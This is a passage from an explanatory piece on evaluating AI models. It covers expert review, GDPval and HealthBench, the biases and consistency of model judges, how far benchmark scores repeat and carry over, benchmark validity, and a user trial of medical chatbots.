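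An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* of 2025, had no controls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff compared 15 of the patches with the human versions and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

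The pilot found none of the passing patches acceptable, compared with 40% in the later study, partly because the later study excused missing tests. The pilot also had only four passing patches. If 40% of passing patches were acceptable, the chance of finding none among four would be about 13%.

### GDPval: models against professionals

OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to booking guest accommodation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from real work and supplied their own finished versions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the professional's, without being told which was which, and explained their choice.

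Agreement between experts was 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. A tie and a win therefore count as half agreement. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would reach 50%, so 71% is above chance but modest.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A preference between two documents combines both qualities, so distinguishing appearance from accuracy required the written reasons.

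Other experts re-examined GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings and judged it unfit for use in another 29%, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so work that loses in GDPval is often still usable.

Models have since overtaken the professionals on this measure. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports roughly 74% wins or ties for the best model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Counting ties in the model's favour makes the models' lead look larger than it is. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with the professionals but scores 60%.

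Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to compare models with one another. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1,866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating had a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional.

### HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

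In HealthBench, also from OpenAI, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation about health. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Some criteria add points for content a reply should include, such as advice to call an ambulance, and others deduct points for content it should avoid. A model judge, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share of available points the reply earns.

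OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 shared criteria to a large sample of replies, usually with two physicians judging each case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Treating every case as having two physicians gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

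Little of this disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed mostly about replies that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. An evaluator may therefore gain more by filling gaps in the test cases than by replacing judges, though missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. More specific criteria would probably help even less. Disagreement was slightly more common when criteria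 used evaluative wording, but the wording and length of the criteria, together with the length of the replies, explained about 1% of the variation.

Scores rose quickly between model generations. In 2025, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. On a harder selection of the conversations, o3 scored 31.6%, so these percentages can only be interpreted alongside the questions used. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 also scored higher than replies written by physicians, though OpenAI cautioned that physicians don't usually answer questions in this form. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations with clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) says that at least three physicians reviewed each example.

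A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a reply could meet every criterion and still include an invented drug interaction. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which inserts errors into replies and grades them again, identifies such fabrications as a blind spot of medical rubrics. One remedy is to check facts separately. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Harvey, work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

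### Replacing experts with a model judge

A model judge can grade thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs for one. To check whether its grades are acceptable, the evaluator has at least two experts grade a sample, then compares how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often the experts agree with each other. In GDPval, an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader was unreliable on them, and still recommends using human experts.

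HealthBench scores judges with a statistic called macro F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met", so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran the comparison on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), another judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672.

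This doesn't make the model a better physician. A judge that always gave the most popular verdict would agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with one another, but it would also share any mistake that most of them make. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation, so scores from the two judges aren't comparable. The comparison with physicians would not reveal this difference, because it covers only criteria shared across conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used the rubrics to grade Google's medical summaries, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation.

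*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also checks whether the results for different models hold up under stricter and more lenient judges. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can tolerate a lenient judge if it is equally lenient to all of them.

Model judges also have biases that an average level of agreement can hide. One is *position bias*, a tendency to prefer the output shown in a particular position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good loan pages 60% of the time, a model whose page always comes first will appear better than the other model. The evaluator can show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses a model judge on GDPval tasks, balances the positions so that neither side benefits on average.

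*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured biases of style in automatic judges. The study used a language model to rewrite replies so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length or flattery, then compared the judges' choices with the majority choice of three people. Across the five features tested, the judges disagreed with people about 39% of the time. General-purpose models acting as judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

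Those judges also favoured longer replies more than people did. Crowd voters like length too, but in ordinary votes a longer reply may contain more information. Here the rewriting was meant to add words without substance, so a preference for length is easier to call a mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. An evaluator can easily repeat the test by padding a few loan pages with empty text.

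*Self-preference* is a judge model's bias towards its own outputs or those of related models. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models than on outputs from other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, although lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader rated OpenAI's models too high or too low. It is safer to use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison, and to check its agreement with experts separately for each model.

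A model that judges one task well may judge another badly. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with human judgements from 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on one test of whether replies followed instructions, but below zero on the safety of conversations. On graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The expert datasets may have been harder, but the result is still a reason for caution about replacing designers with a model and treating its judgements as expert review.

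A model judge can repeat its own verdicts almost perfectly and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (September 2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 replies three times each, with marks out of 100. Nine people scored the same replies.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
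| Average excess over human score | 23 points | 10 points |

The model judge that more often gave the same score when rerun was further from the human scores. The human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. The two model judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either's did with the human scores, so checking one judge against the other would have made it look more trustworthy than it was.

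Both judges are small by current standards, and all the replies came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well today's strongest models would judge loan pages. To find out, the evaluator would need designers' scores for a sample of those pages, including some the judge rated highly and some it rejected.

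## How far a result repeats and carries over

If model A passes 388 of 500 web tasks and model B passes 372, A leads by 3.2 percentage points. That lead may hold only for one batch of outputs and one checker, or it may also hold when the models try again, when the tasks change and when borrowers use the pages. To find out, the evaluator repeats the test and changes more of it each time.

| Repeat | What changes | What the evaluator can say if the result holds |
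|---|---|---|
| Score the saved outputs again | At most the scoring program | These outputs earned this score |
| Run the models again | The outputs | The models usually score about this much on these items |
| Use new items or wording | The questions | A does better than B on tasks of this kind |
| Bring in new judges | The people or models judging | The verdict doesn't depend on one group's taste or severity |
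| Try another task, or real use | Nearly everything | The score helps predict results outside the test |

### Scoring the same outputs again

Fixed checkers and Arena's rating program give exactly the same results when rerun on the same data, but judges are less consistent. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model judges compare about 500 pairs of replies three times each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its verdict, but GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict all three times on only 81% of the pairs. The organiser of an expert review can measure the designers' consistency by showing them a few of the same pages again a month later.

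Two evaluators with the same questions and the same model can report different scores, because the checker is only one part of the pipeline. The wording of the prompt, the generation settings, the rule for finding the answer in the output, and the method of averaging also affect the score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They found 15 kinds of fault, several of which changed a model's score by more than 80 points.

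Some of the largest changes came from scoring alone. In one CTI-Bench task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so it reported 100%, ignoring the other 998. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole output had to match the reference answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

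Other faults affected the outputs. SecEval limited each answer to five tokens (word fragments), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the scoring program found a few correct answer letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Most changes were much smaller. Switching between rules for finding the answer changed the score of the median affected model by 1.3 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. An evaluator who reads twenty outputs will notice a model that returns only error messages, but probably not a fault that changes the score by 1.3 points.

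Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through a common pipeline. Nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on a set of 100 questions from MMLU. Resampling the questions showed that luck in their selection couldn't explain the larger moves. The new rankings may not be correct either, because the common pipeline relies on one model judge to read the answers. Berriche and colleagues present the pipeline as a way to expose faults, not as a universal standard.

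The benchmarks' documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 pipeline settings examined. An evaluator can spare others this trouble by publishing the scoring program and the raw outputs. Anyone who disagrees with a scoring rule can then apply a different one without running the models again.

### Running the same model again

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the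 runs identical, because rounding still varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests.

An agent's total score can stay stable between runs even when many individual task results change. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, two runs will differ on about 112 tasks (2 × 7.5²), but most of these differences cancel out in the total.

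Differences between repeated attempts matter to anyone who depends on a particular task. In one study, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A programmer who can check each attempt and try again might care most about the 52.9%, while a bank that lets the agent work unattended should care more about the 15.5%.

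Other agents' scores vary less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. It fully solved 42 of the tasks in every run, which left little room for variation.

Checked results can vary more between runs than judged ones. *AgentLens* (2026) combines automatic checks of an agent's finished work with judges' scores. Over five runs of the same agent, the checks accounted for 60.5% of the variation in the overall score. The agent passed the checks in every run on 15 of 32 test cases, in no run on one, and in some runs on the other 16. The checkers could still be perfectly consistent, since the agent finished the job in some runs and not in others.

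Averaging over many tasks makes a ranking more stable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make programs run faster, reports three full runs of eight agents. The standard deviation of each agent's score across runs was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last each time.

A company with one task of its own has no such average to rely on. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a model, running each 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Three runs can therefore be too few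 to show which pairing is better, but keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably produced a better program.

Arena votes average over some of this luck, because Arena normally generates new replies for each comparison. Expert reviews rarely do, because the experts would have to read every new output.

Settings can also change between runs by accident. The paper that introduced the CyberMetric benchmark says models should choose words partly at random, but its published program effectively turns this off. Berriche and colleagues found that the score of one model, Primus-Merged, differed by 40 points between the two settings, with results changing on 274 of 500 questions.

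A hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, may itself have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Good code fails this test if there is extra text around it, but a company feeding the output straight into another program would have had the same problem. The same paper mentions a fault that misrouted up to 16% of requests to a hosted service. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which followed hosted GPT models for 18 months, describes a change in prediction accuracy within a single day in November 2024.

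Developers usually announce when they withdraw a model, but, as *AI Assurance* (2026) notes, they don't always announce smaller updates. Once a model is gone, nobody can rerun it, and only its saved outputs can be checked. Evaluators also can't assume that its successor would get the same score. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases in four families of downloadable models and found that scores on its 200 questions changed by six to nine points on average. An evaluator should therefore record the exact version and the date of the test.

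### Trying new items of the same kind

Suppose A and B, the models from the opening example, attempted the same 500 tasks with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 350 | 38 |
| A fails | 22 | 90 |

Only the 60 tasks that one model passed and the other failed affect the difference between them. A's lead is (38 − 22) / 500, or 3.2 points, and its standard error is

√(38 + 22 − (38 − 22)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.0154.

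The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 3.2 ± 3.0 points, or about 0.2 to 6.2. If the tasks are a fair sample, A is probably better on tasks of this kind, but its advantage may be tiny. The evidence is borderline, because if the models were equally good and each of the 60 tasks were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time.

An evaluator who sees only the totals, 77.6% and 74.4%, might treat them as coming from separate samples. The standard error would then be

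√(0.776 × 0.224 / 500 + 0.744 × 0.256 / 500) ≈ 0.0270,

and the interval would run from about −2.1 to 8.5. It is wider because this formula allows for the chance that one model got easier tasks, which can't happen when both attempt the same ones. To match the precision of the paired comparison with separate samples, the evaluator would need about 1,530 tasks for each model. Publishing results for each task, and not just the total, lets other people make the paired comparison.

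The paired interval can still be too narrow if the tasks resemble one another. If ten tasks came from each of 50 software projects, and A's advantage had a correlation of 0.1 between tasks in the same project, the interval would widen to about −1.0 to 7.4. A's lead could then be due to a few projects that happen to suit it.

Rewording the prompt also tests whether a result repeats. Berriche and colleagues gave models the same questions in three ways: directly, with examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was typically 7 points and reached 40, partly because the scoring program read only the last line of the answer. A 3.2-point lead with one form of prompt could easily disappear with another.

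In a preference vote, both models answer the same request, so the comparison is already paired. Visitors also keep supplying new requests, whereas a fixed benchmark needs new items to test whether its ranking of models holds beyond the original ones. In the best-known comparison of old and new items, which used images, the order of models held, but it changed in some later comparisons on language. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes reporting how well models' ranks on the original items predict their ranks in new settings.

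### Bringing in new judges

In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat human evaluations from published research on systems that write text. Each repeat covers one quality, such as readability, on one set of texts. The original researchers supplied detailed instructions, and the laboratories repeating an experiment agreed on how to handle anything that remained unclear.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, list 26 repeated evaluation experiments from 2023 to 2025. They measure how much a system's scores vary between the original and the repeats, as a percentage of the average score, with a correction for the small number of studies. They rate reproducibility as good if the variation is at most about 10%, medium if it is at most about 30%, and poor if it is higher. Reproducibility was good in 8 experiments, medium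 in 13 and poor in 5.

Systems' scores can change while their ranking stays the same, so Belz and colleagues also compare rankings. For the experiments reported in 2025, the table shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order when the experiment was repeated.

| What people judged | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 6 of 6 |
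| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
| Overall quality of summaries | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in another |
| Whether a change of style kept the meaning | 6 of 15 |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, one system's average rating fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the ranking stayed the same because the new judges were harsher on every system. In the experiment on changes of style, the system that had ranked first fell to last.

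The individual reports are just as mixed. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a study of explanations for fact checks and found support for its main conclusions. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, failed to reproduce a study of how fluent generated text was. They had limited information about the original and couldn't recruit from the same group of people.

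Results tended to be more repeatable with more judges and only two or three possible answers. Variation averaged 16% when people compared outputs and 23% when they rated each output alone. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so these factors may not have caused the differences in repeatability.

Judgements on questions with a right answer were not always more repeatable than judgements of quality. In the study of scientific definitions, the original judges found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' texts, while the new judges found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. Each group had only two judges, who had to research unfamiliar terms. The two least repeatable of the 26 experiments asked people to count contradicted facts or redundancies. This may be partly because a small difference is a large percentage when the average count is close to zero. Still, a factual question may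 not produce repeatable judgements if the answer takes effort to find.

Results based on votes or expert review may also fail to repeat. Removing two votes could change first place on Chatbot Arena, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. For reference-based scores, a second, independently written reference implementation is the closest equivalent to a new judge.

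Evaluators increasingly use a second model judge instead of new people. Han and Kim had their five judges compare 4,000 pairs of replies on which visitors to Arena had voted. The replies came from nine models, which form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked 34 of these model pairs in the same order as the visitors. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each matched the visitors on 30, and GPT-6 Luna matched them on 21. Guessing would match about 18. Lower agreement doesn't show that the larger Claude models are worse judges, since the visitors may have preferred the wrong reply.

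Requiring judges from two companies to agree helped only in some cases. Visitors clearly preferred one model in 23 of the pairs compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the visitors on 22 and were wrong on the same one, so adding the second judge gained nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the visitors on seven. Luna and Haiku reached the same conclusion on eight pairs and were right on seven of them, but requiring them to agree left the other 15 pairs without an answer. An evaluator without human votes would not know which case applied.

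In *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, changing the model judge moved scores by 13 to 17 points but left the order of the systems unchanged. Five human experts also chose the same top three systems.

### Carrying a score over to another test

If benchmark scores predicted what people like, developers could avoid many expensive human evaluations. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this with four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They scored each version on 160 benchmarks and paid 2,104 people to compare its replies with GPT-3.5's in over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations.

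Most benchmark scores correlated strongly with the human ratings, but the correlation was weak for help with language and for open questions. For safety and for attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, the versions with better benchmark scores tended to get worse human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety tests may be poor.

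Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human scores, which makes 8,800 combinations, but they used only four models. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two unrelated rankings of four models will also match exactly one time in 24 on average, so many of the 8,800 combinations could match by chance. The study found that three underlying patterns explained all the correlations, but four models can't produce more than three.

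The models were also closely related and differed mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If larger versions are better at both trivia and career advice, scores on the two will correlate even if knowing trivia doesn't improve the advice. The correlation might then disappear among models of equal size from different companies. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted each model's ratings quite well from the other three, but they warn that the result may not extend to other models. The comparison of French votes with Epoch AI's index covers more models, 38 in all, but with a correlation of about 0.7, the two can still rank many models differently.

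Benchmarks predict one another fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that estimates a new model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. In the cybersecurity audit, a single scale from weak to strong accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks. Yet when two benchmarks tested the same skill, such as naming the group behind an attack, their rankings of the ten models agreed only weakly.

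A gain can also shrink when the data changes. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, agents improved a program that predicted flight delays for 2006. On flights from 2007, the improved versions' advantage over the original program was only a third as large.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A score is unlikely to carry over if the test did not measure the ability in its title. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024.

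| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Score at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Use human ratings for at least part of the score | 13.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Offer evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

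Almost half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from sources that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% took some of them from such sources. This can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that students take without a calculator uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

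The reviewers also used judgement. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa. The review excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, too. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but moderate disagreement between reviewers couldn't raise 16% to a majority.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability being tested, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items and disclose the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking for leakage, comparing models statistically, studying the errors and explaining why the score supports the claim. For the loan task, keeping other abilities from affecting the score would mean testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format.

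### Results when people use the model

The hardest test is whether a good score leads to good results for users. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults without expert knowledge to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked. Each participant read one or two descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that might explain them and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the reference answers.

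When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that participants using the models had. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

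Much of the information disappeared in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also failed to pick out the correct suggestions, perhaps because only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

Standard tests did not predict this. A model sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions when fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Results from patients simulated by a language model were also too good, and only weakly related to those of real participants.

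The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the answer. The study still shows that a model can score 95% on its own without benefiting its users, but it doesn't show how well today's models would help patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, gather 28 cases from education, medicine, software and law in which systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. Because the cases are all known failures, they can't show how common such failures are. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how much a system changes what its users can do, including what they can do later without it.

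A lender could run a similar trial by randomly assigning first-time buyers to model A's loan page, model B's page or the lender's existing repayment table. Each buyer would work out which of several loans they could afford and then rate the page they had used. Their answers would show whether either model's page helped, and their ratings would show whether buyers preferred the page that helped.
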